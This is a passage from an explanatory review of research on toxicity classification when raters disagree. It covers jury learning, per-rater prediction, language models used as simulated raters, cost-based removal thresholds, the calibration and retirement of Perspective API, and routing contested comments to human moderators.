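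With many juries, the result is close to a weighted average:

jury score ≈ Σ (seats for group k ÷ 12) × (average predicted rating in group k)

Jury learning therefore resembles the survey weighting described earlier, but it uses predicted ratings instead of real ones. This lets it include a group's predicted view of a comment that nobody in the group has rated.

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. Suppose the average predicted rating is 1.4 in one group and 0.6 in another. A jury with five seats for the first group and seven for the second gives a score of 0.93, which is non-toxic. Moving two seats to the first group raises the score to 1.07, which reverses the decision. The jury's make-up can also depend on the topic, for example with more seats for women when a comment is about women.

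Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 5,000 comments that were new to the model. A standard classifier, which predicts one rating per comment for all raters, was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12 compared with 0.83 for Asian raters. The full model nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters.

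Another test compared predictions with the average rating from ten real people on 550 comments. The jury model's error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. However, the jury model had information about which ten people to predict, which a site would not have when predicting what its readers in general will think.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, to design the jury they wanted, and could analyze 16 of the designs. The moderators gave non-white raters 2.9 times the share they had in the dataset and non-binary raters 31.5 times. Their juries reached a different decision from the standard classifier on 13.6% of comments (rounded to 14% in the paper's summary). Two randomly chosen raters disagreed on the comments whose decisions changed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

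The 13.6% reflects both the choice of jury and a change in the underlying model. Two models with different errors will disagree about some borderline comments even if they represent the same people. Running the jury model with the dataset's own mix of raters would have shown how many decisions changed because of the change in model. The juries' decisions do fit the chosen people better, since the average error in predicting their ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

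### Knowing the person and knowing the group

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether knowing a rater's demographic group helps a model that already has that person's ratings. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They gave each of 5,002 raters from the same survey an output layer, as Davani and colleagues had done. They then added a layer for each group, such as one for all the women, between the shared text encoder and the individual output layers. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups so that the added layers no longer matched real groups.

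| Raters | F1, no group layers | F1, real groups | F1, shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

The real groups made no statistically significant difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This is compatible with the jury results, because Gordon and colleagues found that group information helps a model that has no other information about the rater, while Orlikowski and colleagues found that it adds little to a model that already has about 20 of the rater's answers. Both findings fit the survey evidence on groups, since groups can differ on average even when most of the variation is within them.

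*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a follow-up with a language model, casts doubt on even the smaller benefit. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including one on the offensiveness of Reddit comments and one on the safety of chatbot conversations. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

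When the same raters appeared in training and testing, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and rater ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no further difference. When the test raters were new, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone, and ID numbers couldn't help because the model had never seen those raters' ratings.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain this by noting that demographics helped most with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and gave no consistent benefit for raters who shared a common combination. The model had apparently used unique combinations to identify individual raters, learning how one person rates rather than how people with those characteristics do. The group-only version of jury learning may have benefited in the same way, because it had seven characteristics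 per rater and some combinations may have belonged to only one person.

Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, compared more kinds of information about the raters in Kumar and colleagues' survey. Besides demographics, they used each rater's earlier ratings and survey answers, such as which forums they use and whether they consider toxic content a problem. In their best method, they combined this information and the comment into one text, converted the text to numbers with an OpenAI model, and trained a small network to predict the rating from those numbers. The table gives the average error on the five-step scale for the larger and smaller of two OpenAI models.

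| Information given with the comment | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Demographics | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Earlier ratings | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Survey answers | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Earlier ratings and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Earlier ratings, survey answers and guessed demographics | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Earlier ratings, survey answers and true demographics | 0.61 | 0.66 |

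The best result, an error of 0.61, equals that of jury learning. The guessed demographics came from a separate model, which predicted them from the person's survey answers and earlier ratings. They worked nearly as well as the true ones for the smaller model and for two language models that made predictions from prompts. Jaggi and colleagues conclude that demographics may add little to what survey answers already reveal. The larger model fits this conclusion less well, since true demographics reduced its error from 0.69 to 0.61. But its results are erratic. Adding survey answers to earlier ratings made its predictions worse, and the paper gives no margins of error.

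The choice of method also mattered. A recommender-style model that learned a list of numbers for each rater had an error of about 0.8, hardly better than a baseline's 0.81. Jury learning, however, had succeeded with a similar idea on the same data.

### The 2025 shared task

The Learning with Disagreements competition lets researchers compare such methods on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* reports that 15 teams predicted the distribution of answers, individual raters' answers, or both. None of the four datasets covered toxicity. The closest contained short Twitter and Reddit exchanges in nine languages, with about five people per exchange judging whether the reply was ironic.

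The winning system, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt, followed by the new text. It still got 28.9% of individual irony judgments wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

Systems did much better on two smaller datasets, where the same four people judged whether questions were paraphrases or whether one sentence followed from another. On the second task, the best error rate was 0.124, compared with 0.345 for the baseline. Those raters had also explained their answers in writing, and the leading systems used the explanations. Few toxicity datasets include similar explanations.

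Opt-ICL, a competition entry, predicted a rater's answers much better when it was given examples of that rater's other answers, while demographic information made a negligible difference. However, another team found that including nationality and ethnicity improved the predictions of a smaller model, RoBERTa. All the test raters had appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new raters.

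The top three teams overall predicted individual raters' answers and then combined them to get the distribution, which suggests that modeling individuals can help predict the split. It isn't always necessary, since a team that used no information about individual raters tied with Opt-ICL for first place in predicting the distribution for irony.

### Language models as stand-in raters

A language model can also imitate a kind of person without any examples of their ratings. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026), for instance, includes a prompt to imagine being a given persona and consider how that person would feel about the text. Running the prompt with many personas gives a simulated pool of raters.

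*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) found that adding demographic descriptions to prompts changed up to 80% of predictions. Some changes are desirable if the people described really disagree. But the results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model, neither of which affects what real people think. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found that adding demographics to prompts had inconsistent effects when they hadn't trained the model on the raters' answers. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens, cites evidence that persona descriptions explain only a small part of the variation in people's answers, and that language models show less disagreement than humans do.

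A simpler approach is to ask a model what share of raters would say yes. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, gave models the human raters' guidelines and compared this approach with asking for the most likely human answer ten times and counting the results. Asking for the share directly was closer to the human split in 92.5% of comparisons on random samples. This makes sense because a model that correctly predicts that 60% of people would say "hateful" could answer "hateful" all ten times, giving a predicted share of 100%.

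Ni and colleagues compared chat models that answered immediately, the same models when they wrote out their reasoning first, and reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, trained on problems with checkable answers. They also trained small models on the fractions from human raters. The table gives results for hate speech in the Gab Hate Corpus, averaged over five sizes of language model. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual fractions. Contested posts are those where at least two raters dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters.

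| Method | Error, random posts | Error, contested posts | Correlation with human disagreement, random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, immediate answer | 0.229 | 0.233 | 0.36 |
| Chat models, written reasoning | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.36 |
| Reasoning models | 0.177 | 0.222 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa, trained on human fractions | 0.115 | 0.256 | 0.55 |

When chat models wrote out their reasoning, their predictions matched the raters more closely on both sets of posts. Across the study's five datasets, which also cover emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, this reduced the error in about 70% of comparisons. Reasoning models were closer to the human split than chat models in 62% of comparisons on random samples but only 18% on contested samples. Making the reasoning models reason for longer rarely helped.

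The summary's conclusion that this kind of reasoning "degrades performance in disagreement modeling" depends largely on results for the contested items. On these, the actual fraction always lies between one third and two thirds, so answering 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.167. Every language model did worse than this on the contested hate speech posts, where the lowest error was 0.170. A model can score better on this test by moving its answers towards the middle, even if it can't identify which posts are contested. DeBERTa's poor result on the contested items is also partly due to how the researchers chose the posts. If 25% of people would object to a post, two of its five raters will sometimes object by chance, and a model that correctly predicts 0.25 will then seem to underestimate the disagreement.

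Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning for 40 items on which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different predictions. For 85% of them, the reasoning model's text focused on the guidelines, as if everyone would apply them alike, while the chat model's text discussed people's different backgrounds. This could explain why the reasoning models predicted too little disagreement.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the reasoning text from the effect of the model's existing tendencies. The text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy (whether the model picked the single right answer), while the model's tendencies accounted for over 80% of the variation in how it ranked the possible answers. Reasoning improved the match with human distributions overall, but it mostly determined which answer ranked first and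 had much less effect on the order of the rest.

These experiments don't establish how well current models would do, because Ni and colleagues' models date from early 2025 or before. In the Arabic sexism study, researchers asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three people would object, and its answers came closer to the raters' split than those of models trained on the raters' labels. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, trained models had usually done better, including on random hate speech posts.

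### New raters, privacy and stereotypes

Predicting individuals works best when the dataset has many ratings from each person, but toxicity datasets often have few. Xu and Jurgens describe partial pooling as the most successful compromise. The model estimates each rater's habits separately but shifts the estimates towards those for other raters. Jury learning similarly combines information about a person with information about their groups. The less a person has rated, the more their predicted vote reflects other people's opinions.

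Even perfect predictions would describe only the people in the dataset. Suppose a per-rater model predicted the labels of all 18 Gab raters without error. The fraction would no longer depend on which three raters happened to see a post, a chance effect that gives it a standard error of up to 0.29. But as an estimate of opinion in the larger population those 18 came from, the fraction would still have a standard error of up to 0.12. Adding more posts would not reduce this error, because it depends on the number of raters.

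The same applies to a jury, where a seat for "a Black woman" goes to one of the Black women who took Kumar and colleagues' survey. The 2025 results give little reason to think the model could predict another Black woman's answers from her demographics. A forum that wants its own members on the jury would probably need them to rate some comments first. About 20 comments each might be enough, since jury learning and Jaggi and colleagues' work were both based on roughly that many.

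Collecting that information creates a privacy problem. Storing answers under a persistent identifier lets someone build a profile of a rater's opinions, and Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker could link these records to other data and expose private facts such as sexual orientation. They propose telling raters about this risk and investigating differential privacy, a technique that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a trained model. Leaving out the demographic questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because Jaggi and colleagues could use the other survey answers to guess a rater's race correctly 47% of the time and gender 63% of the time. They recommend looking for questions that improve predictions without revealing so much.

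Another objection is that these models can stereotype groups. Xu and Jurgens warn that when a model has little data about a group, its predictions may misrepresent the people they are supposed to include. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system samples individual raters instead of predicting one opinion for each group, and that its interface shows how much members of a group differ. This answers the objection only if the individual predictions are accurate, because the model may base its prediction for a rater with few ratings largely on the rater's group. Gordon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting errors separately for each group and having the people concerned check the predictions.

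Someone choosing a jury can also easily bias it, by leaving out the people a comment attacks or selecting people who share their own prejudices. Gordon and colleagues accept this but argue that ordinary classifiers already give more weight to some people's judgments without anyone having chosen those people. They want organizations to publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try alternatives. They also say that a company remains responsible for its classifier's decisions and can't blame a simulated jury.

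## Thresholds: from a predicted fraction to a decision

Even a site that knows exactly what fraction of its readers would object to a comment has to decide whether to remove it. If 70% would object, removing the comment deprives the other 30% of something they find acceptable, while leaving it up exposes the 70% to something they find toxic. The right threshold depends on how bad each outcome is.

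### Setting the threshold from costs

Let q be the predicted share of readers who would find a comment toxic. Suppose that removing it costs a for each reader who finds it fine, and leaving it up costs b for each reader who finds it toxic. The average cost per reader is then

- a(1 − q) if the site removes the comment
- bq if the site leaves it up

Removing the comment is cheaper when bq is greater than a(1 − q), which means

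q > a ÷ (a + b)

If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as an unwanted exposure (a = 3b), the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. With 100 readers and b = 1, removing a comment with a share of 0.7 does 30 × 3 = 90 units of harm and leaving it up does 70, so it stays up. At a share of 0.8, removing it does 60 units of harm and leaving it up does 80, so it is removed.

A site that always follows the majority would remove both comments. That rule is the special case where a = b and the threshold is 0.5. When a and b differ, it will sometimes choose the worse option, because it treats a comment that 51% of readers dislike the same as one that 99% dislike.

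The cost rule also works when the prediction is somewhat uncertain, because both costs are linear in q and so only its average matters. If a comment's true share is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, the site can act as if it were 0.8.

Statistics can't determine a and b, and their values may depend on who sets them. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the number of ads they saw. A company that counts only lost activity might therefore see little harm in leaving toxic comments up, however its readers feel about them. The formula also gives every objection the same weight, so a site would need a separate rule for credible threats. The value of a also depends on the action, since a warning that lets the commenter rephrase does much less harm than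 a deletion and can therefore have a lower threshold.

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over between models

A threshold of 0.75 derived by weighing the two kinds of error applies to the share of readers who find a comment toxic. A model trained on majority votes instead predicts the chance that most raters would call the comment toxic. The table shows the effect of applying 0.75 to three ideal models.

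| Training target | Score when 75% of people would object | Share at which the score reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Votes, at least 6 of 10 raters | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Votes, at least 2 of 4 raters | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With the four-rater model, the site would start removing comments that only 54% of readers find toxic. At a = 3b, the loss from removing such a comment is about two and a half times the loss from leaving it up.

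For these ideal models, the site could correct the mistake by raising the threshold to 0.92 or 0.95. Real models can't tell all comments apart, so no single conversion from vote-trained score to average share works for them. In the earlier example of ten comments that a model couldn't distinguish, the average share was 0.42 and the vote-trained score was 0.6. Suppose another ten such comments have many raters each, and six have a share of 1 and four have a share of 0.4. They would also get a vote-trained score of 0.6, but their average share is 0.76. The cost rule would remove them and leave the first ten up, which no threshold on the vote-trained score can do.

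### The equal-error threshold

Wulczyn and colleagues needed a threshold for estimating how common personal attacks were on Wikipedia, rather than for deciding which comments to remove. They looked for the threshold at which the number of harmless comments wrongly flagged equals the number of attacks missed, so that the two kinds of error cancel out in the total. Precision and recall are also equal at this threshold, because the number of flagged comments equals the number of attacks.

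Their equal-error threshold was 0.425, with precision and recall both at 0.63 and a false-positive rate of 0.0034. In 100,000 random comments, of which about 900 are attacks, the classifier would catch about 570 attacks, miss about 330 and wrongly flag about 330 other comments. More than a third of the flagged comments would not be attacks by the majority's standard, even though the false-positive rate is low, because that rate is a share of the roughly 99,000 harmless comments.

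A model trained on fractions can score a comment below 0.5 even when most raters called it an attack, so a threshold below 0.5 isn't surprising. Using 0.425 as the threshold for deleting comments would imply that wrongly removing a comment is only about three quarters as bad as leaving an attack up, and Wulczyn and colleagues didn't propose it for that use.

The errors cancel only when attacks are about as common as in the data used to set the threshold. Among comments by blocked users, 16.9% were attacks, but the classifier would flag only 10.9% if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same on these comments. Wulczyn and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing the classifier's attack rates with those from human labels in subgroups, including comments from different years and comments by logged-in and anonymous users. They found the rates similar enough to use the threshold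 for their analysis.

They also corrected one finding for the threshold's errors. For 11.3% of the flagged comments, Wikipedia's moderators had warned or blocked the author within a week. Dividing by the precision of 0.63 raises this to 17.9% of true attacks. This assumes that moderators never acted after the wrongly flagged comments.

The equal-error threshold doesn't necessarily give the highest F1, although Wulczyn and colleagues argue that it does because precision and recall both change steadily with the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold flags 300 more of the 100,000 comments, and 120 of those are attacks. Precision falls to 0.57 and recall rises to 0.76, so F1 rises from 0.63 to 0.65.

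### Where to cut the test labels

Precision and recall require a second threshold, which is easier to overlook. Someone has to decide what fraction of raters makes a test comment count as toxic. Imagine 1,000 comments with four raters each:

| Raters who said "toxic" | Comments | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 4 |
| 1 | 120 | 12 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |

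The classifier flags the same 60 comments however the test labels are cut, but its results change completely:

| A comment is toxic if | Toxic comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 rater objects | 200 | 93% | 28% | 0.43 |
| At least 2 object | 80 | 73% | 55% | 0.63 |
| At least 3 object | 30 | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |
| All 4 object | 10 | 17% | 100% | 0.29 |

A higher cut can only lower precision, since some flagged comments stop counting as toxic. Recall rises here because the classifier is better at catching comments that more raters call toxic. The second and third rows differ only in how ties are treated.

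Real ratings leave as much room for choice. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020), five trained annotators labeled the same 1,000 tweets. The strictest called 103 toxic and the most lenient only 12. A test set built from these labels would contain at least 103 toxic tweets if one annotator's toxic label were enough, and at most 12 if all five had to agree.

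Selecting comments by their number of raters can also change the share that are toxic. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) kept only the Civil Comments posts with at least ten raters, to measure disagreement better. The share of toxic comments rose from 7.9% to 38.5%, presumably because Jigsaw had collected extra ratings mainly where the first raters disagreed. A classifier that catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others would have a precision of 58% on the full data and 91% on the selected comments. In practice the selected comments are also harder to classify, so results on the two sets can't be compared without knowing how each was built.

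### What Perspective's scores mean

Perspective API raised these questions on a large scale, handling 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Researchers have repeated Jigsaw's explanation of the score as a share of people. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains a score of 0.7 as 7 out of 10 people. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains the score similarly but then averages the scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, insults and identity attacks. That average no longer corresponds to the share of people who would make any one judgment about a comment.

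*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of whether language models produce toxic text, treats the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrates it with isotonic regression. This method adjusts the model's raw scores, without reversing their order, to match how often comments are toxic in a reference dataset. The adjusted scores therefore depend on which dataset is used. Hartmann and colleagues say that Jigsaw used one in which half the comments were toxic, and conclude that the score doesn't measure prevalence, severity or agreement among raters.

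To see the effect, suppose that a site's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in the balanced set but only 5% are toxic. The odds that a comment is toxic are then

odds on the site = [score ÷ (1 − score)] × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)

In the balanced set, a comment with a score of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 of being toxic. On the site, the odds are 0.21 to 1, or a probability of 17%. Most comments with that score on the site would therefore be harmless, even though the scores were perfectly calibrated on the balanced set.

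Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective scores on tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. They took 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide band of scores and estimated, for each score, the chance that most of their five annotators would label a tweet toxic. At a score of about 0.7, that chance was only about 0.2. The scores ranked tweets well, with an AUC of 0.90, but greatly overstated how likely the tweets were to be toxic. Recalibration reduced the Brier score on held-out tweets from 0.25 to 0.06.

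A site or researcher can do the same with its own comments by sampling evenly across the scores, having people rate the sample, and fitting a new curve. For the cost rule, the curve should predict the fraction of raters rather than the majority vote. In Vidgen and colleagues' data, the curve's precision was improving only slowly by 1,000 tweets.

### Recommended thresholds and the Coral default

Advice on Perspective's threshold has varied. Vidgen and colleagues give Jigsaw's recommendation as 0.8. *The Constant in HATE* (2024) used 0.75 and also attributes its figure to the documentation, while the GitHub discussion of Unitary's models mentions 0.7 for social scientists. In VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, Jigsaw says that it concentrates on reducing false positives at "the high toxicity thresholds that most Perspective users employ".

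Researchers often use lower thresholds. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) describes 0.5 to 0.7 as the usual range. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023) chose 0.6 because it best matched a hand-labeled sample of tweets, with 95% accuracy. Agreement with hand labels is a better reason than convention, although almost any threshold can have high accuracy if few tweets are toxic.

The choice of threshold can change a study's findings. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates Vidgen and colleagues studied, received 3,700 tweets during the campaign. Two scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, and the timing of the abuse also looked different at the two thresholds. Vidgen and colleagues recommend adding up recalibrated probabilities instead of counting tweets above a threshold, so that 50 tweets with a probability of 0.2 count as about 10 toxic ones. This lets researchers who only need totals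 avoid a threshold, but moderators still need one because they must decide whether each comment appears.

Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for the news-site commenting tool Talk, describes a system with a default threshold of 0.8:

1. If a new comment scores above 0.8, the tool warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite it.
2. If the rewritten comment scores below 0.8, it appears normally.
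3. If it still scores above 0.8, the tool hides it and sends it to a moderator.
4. The moderator, who can see the score, publishes or rejects it.

A threshold of 0.8, read literally as a share of readers, would mean that a wrongful removal is four times as bad as an unwanted exposure. But the first step only interrupts the commenter, and the third hides the comment only until a moderator looks at it. Both are milder than deletion, so a site that weighs the two harms this way could reasonably set a lower threshold if it had enough moderators. The tool uses the same threshold for both steps. Its settings page, Coral's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, also lists a default time limit of 300 milliseconds, after which the tool skips the toxicity check.

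The New York Times worked with Jigsaw on Moderator, a tool that helps staff sort comments by their scores. Before that, according to Jigsaw's *Case Studies*, the newspaper could moderate comments on only about 10% of its articles. Sorting depends on the order of the scores, which Vidgen and colleagues found to be good, and much less on whether 0.8 means 80%.

### Comparing the scores with 17,280 people

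Kumar and colleagues tested Perspective against the ratings from their survey. They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", meaning that at least three of its five raters chose that level or higher. By this standard, 24% of comments with Perspective scores from 0.6 to 0.7 were toxic, as were 37% of those from 0.8 to 0.9 and 51% of those above 0.9. The last figure is a share of comments, although the paper's summary describes it as half of participants agreeing with Perspective. One caption gives it as 45%.

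If 90% of people found a comment at least moderately toxic, three or more of five raters would say so 99% of the time. The gap between 99% and 51% is too large to be due to chance. Some of it comes from setting the cutoff at "moderately toxic", since a person who finds a comment "slightly toxic" might well count among Jigsaw's 8 out of 10. The comments also came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, where readers may be used to rougher language than on the news sites and Wikipedia pages that supplied much of Perspective's training data. The oversampling of borderline comments doesn't explain the gap, because each figure covers a single band of scores.

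Two people sorted the 100 comments that Perspective had overrated most. Of these, 82% contained swearing that participants didn't mind, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83 although every rater found it not at all toxic. Among the 100 it had underrated most, 39% attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ people. No threshold can fix both problems, because raising it to stop flagging the compliment would also miss even more of the attacks.

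Kumar and colleagues conclude that Perspective tends toward false positives, which makes it better suited to sorting comments or informing moderators than to automatic removal. Instagram's filter, which warns users before they post an abusive comment, tends toward false negatives. It flagged only 41 of 150 comments that participants had rated very toxic, and none of 50 harmless ones.

The same threshold can also be stricter in one language than in another. Nogara and colleagues scored German tweets about covid-19 vaccines and their English translations. The median score fell from 0.132 in German to 0.012 in English, and on average about four times as many tweets and users would have faced moderation in German as in English. Translating Italian tweets barely changed their scores, so the German model is a likelier cause than machine translation softening the insults.

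### Personal thresholds

If readers disagree about what they want to see, each could have their own threshold. Jigsaw built the browser extension Tune on this idea. Kumar and colleagues tested the idea by asking participants whether they personally wanted to see each comment, and then looking for the Perspective threshold that gave the best F1, first for everyone together and then for each person.

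| Threshold | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| One per age group | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One per person (average) | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Accuracy improved for 71.5% of participants, and Kumar and colleagues report an average gain of 86%. Thresholds for other groupings improved accuracy less than those for age. Grouping people by politics or LGBTQ identity left accuracy at 0.37, and grouping them by race lowered it slightly.

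The 86% improvement is large mainly because the shared threshold did so badly. Its precision of 0.35 and accuracy of 0.37 mean it hid nearly everything, while people objected to only about 35% of the comments. A filter that hid nothing would therefore have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds. The shared threshold did badly because it was chosen to maximize F1, which doesn't count acceptable comments correctly left visible.

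The figures for personal thresholds probably also overstate the method's accuracy. Each person rated about 20 comments, and Kumar and colleagues fitted the person's threshold to those ratings but describe no separate set for testing it. Anyone who objected to none of the comments got a threshold of 1, which guarantees near-perfect accuracy. For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which hides every comment. The wide spread of thresholds is good evidence that people want different things, but it is uncertain how much better a personal threshold would work on new comments.

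A personal threshold changes how many comments a reader sees but not how they are ranked. Someone who tolerates swearing but not contempt for immigrants needs a different ranking, which models of individual raters are meant to provide.

### Silent retraining and the end of the service

A threshold also becomes outdated if the model behind it changes. Vidgen and colleagues understood Jigsaw's calibration as an attempt to keep 0.8 useful as new versions replaced old ones, but scores still changed. *RealToxicityPrompts* scored its prompts in 2020 and called about 22,000 of them toxic because they scored above 0.5. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) scored the same prompts again in February 2023 and found that the average toxicity score had fallen by 34%.

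Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, report that rescoring moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on HELM, a set of benchmarks. A developer who compared a new model's scores with published scores from an earlier version of Perspective could therefore have reported progress that came only from the update. Vidgen and colleagues found that the old scores overstated toxicity, so the new ones may well have been more accurate, but researchers couldn't choose a version or see a list of changes.

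Of the 241 papers, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 compared other classifiers with it, and 18 critiqued it. Hartmann and colleagues found that many studies turned scores into labels at an arbitrary threshold, often without reporting it. Without the threshold and the date of scoring, nobody can tell which comments a study counted as toxic.

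The service closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen as AI has improved, and that it won't help users move to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with it. A site that switches to another classifier has to set its threshold again, preferably using ratings of its own comments, because 0.8 may not select similar comments.

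### Limits of outside audits

Audits of Perspective compare its scores with the judgments of people whom Jigsaw didn't choose. A mismatch can come from the model, a different pool of raters, a different question or a different cutoff between toxic and non-toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. Jigsaw's rating instructions also let people mark a comment as toxic for being rude or for being likely to drive someone away, whereas the public definition requires both. Outside auditors can measure that German text scores higher or that swearing raises scores too much, but they can't trace either problem to the raters, their instructions or the training.

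The scores also can't be used to tell what happened to a comment. At the New York Times, a wrong score of 0.9 might only move a comment up a moderator's list, while another site might delete it automatically. Kumar and colleagues' participants never saw the conversation around a comment, which a moderator would see. To measure the harm a threshold does, an auditor would need the site's own records of warnings, removals and appeals, and some way to find out how readers reacted. Even then, the auditor could only check whether the site's decisions fit its values of a and b, not whether those values were fair.

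### Sending contested comments to people

A site can also leave some decisions to a moderator. Villate-Castillo and colleagues designed a system that does this when the model is uncertain about the majority vote or expects raters to disagree. They define disagreement from the rater fraction f:

disagreement = 1 − 2 × |f − 0.5|

It is 0 when raters are unanimous, 0.6 when seven of ten agree, and 1 for an even split. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict both the majority vote and this number. To turn the predictions into decisions about review, they used conformal prediction, a way of deriving error margins from how wrong a model was on comments it hadn't trained on:

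1. Set aside some labeled comments for calibration. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Find the value that 90% of these errors don't exceed. With 999 comments, this is the 900th smallest error. Suppose it is 0.65.
3. For a new comment, keep every label with an error of at most 0.65, which means a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives "toxic" 0.8, only "toxic" remains. If it gives "toxic" 0.6 and "not toxic" 0.4, both remain, and the comment goes to a moderator.
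4. Do something similar for disagreement. Find the margin that covers 90% of the model's errors, and add it to the new prediction. If the result exceeds a limit that the moderators have chosen, the comment also goes to them.

The labels kept in step 3 include the true majority vote at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is. With a poor model, step 3 keeps both labels more often. The guarantee requires new comments to resemble the calibration comments, so it could fail after a sudden news event. It also doesn't apply to each kind of comment separately, so the rate could be much lower than 90% for sarcasm if it were higher for other comments.

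Predicting disagreement as well as toxicity raised the F1 score only slightly, from 71.6 to 72.5 in the best version. F1 was about 81 on the comments where the model kept a single label, so leaving out the uncertain comments made the remaining decisions more reliable. A moderator reviewing the uncertain comments would correct the model's choice on about 41% of them and confirm it on the rest.

Finding the contested comments was harder. In the same version, the interval around each predicted disagreement was about 0.64 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. To catch 85% of contested comments, the system also had to flag 56% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 comments were contested, it would send moderators about 620 comments, including 170 contested ones. Two separate models did almost exactly as well. Another version caught 95% of contested comments and flagged 43% of the others. However, its intervals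 contained the true disagreement only 79% of the time instead of the intended 90%, and its flags correlated only weakly with actual disagreement (0.20).

These results come from comments with at least ten raters each, and 38.5% of the comments were toxic. Villate-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the system on a more typical mix of comments. No moderators took part, so the experiment measures which comments would reach them but not how well they would decide.

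How much a moderator can help depends on why the prediction is near 0.5. Suppose a = b = 1 and the model predicts a share of 0.5 for each comment in a group. If half the comments have a true share of 0.1 and half 0.9, but the model can't distinguish them, deciding automatically gives an average loss of 0.5 per reader. A moderator who can distinguish them reduces this to 0.1. If every comment instead has a true share of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 whatever the moderator decides.

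Sending a comment to a moderator because the model predicts disagreement therefore does not by itself benefit readers. It can still be worthwhile if the moderator can see the conversation, knows the site's rules or can do something other than delete the comment, such as asking the author to rephrase it. When the problem is instead that the model's prediction of readers' opinions is uncertain, asking a few more readers might work just as well.
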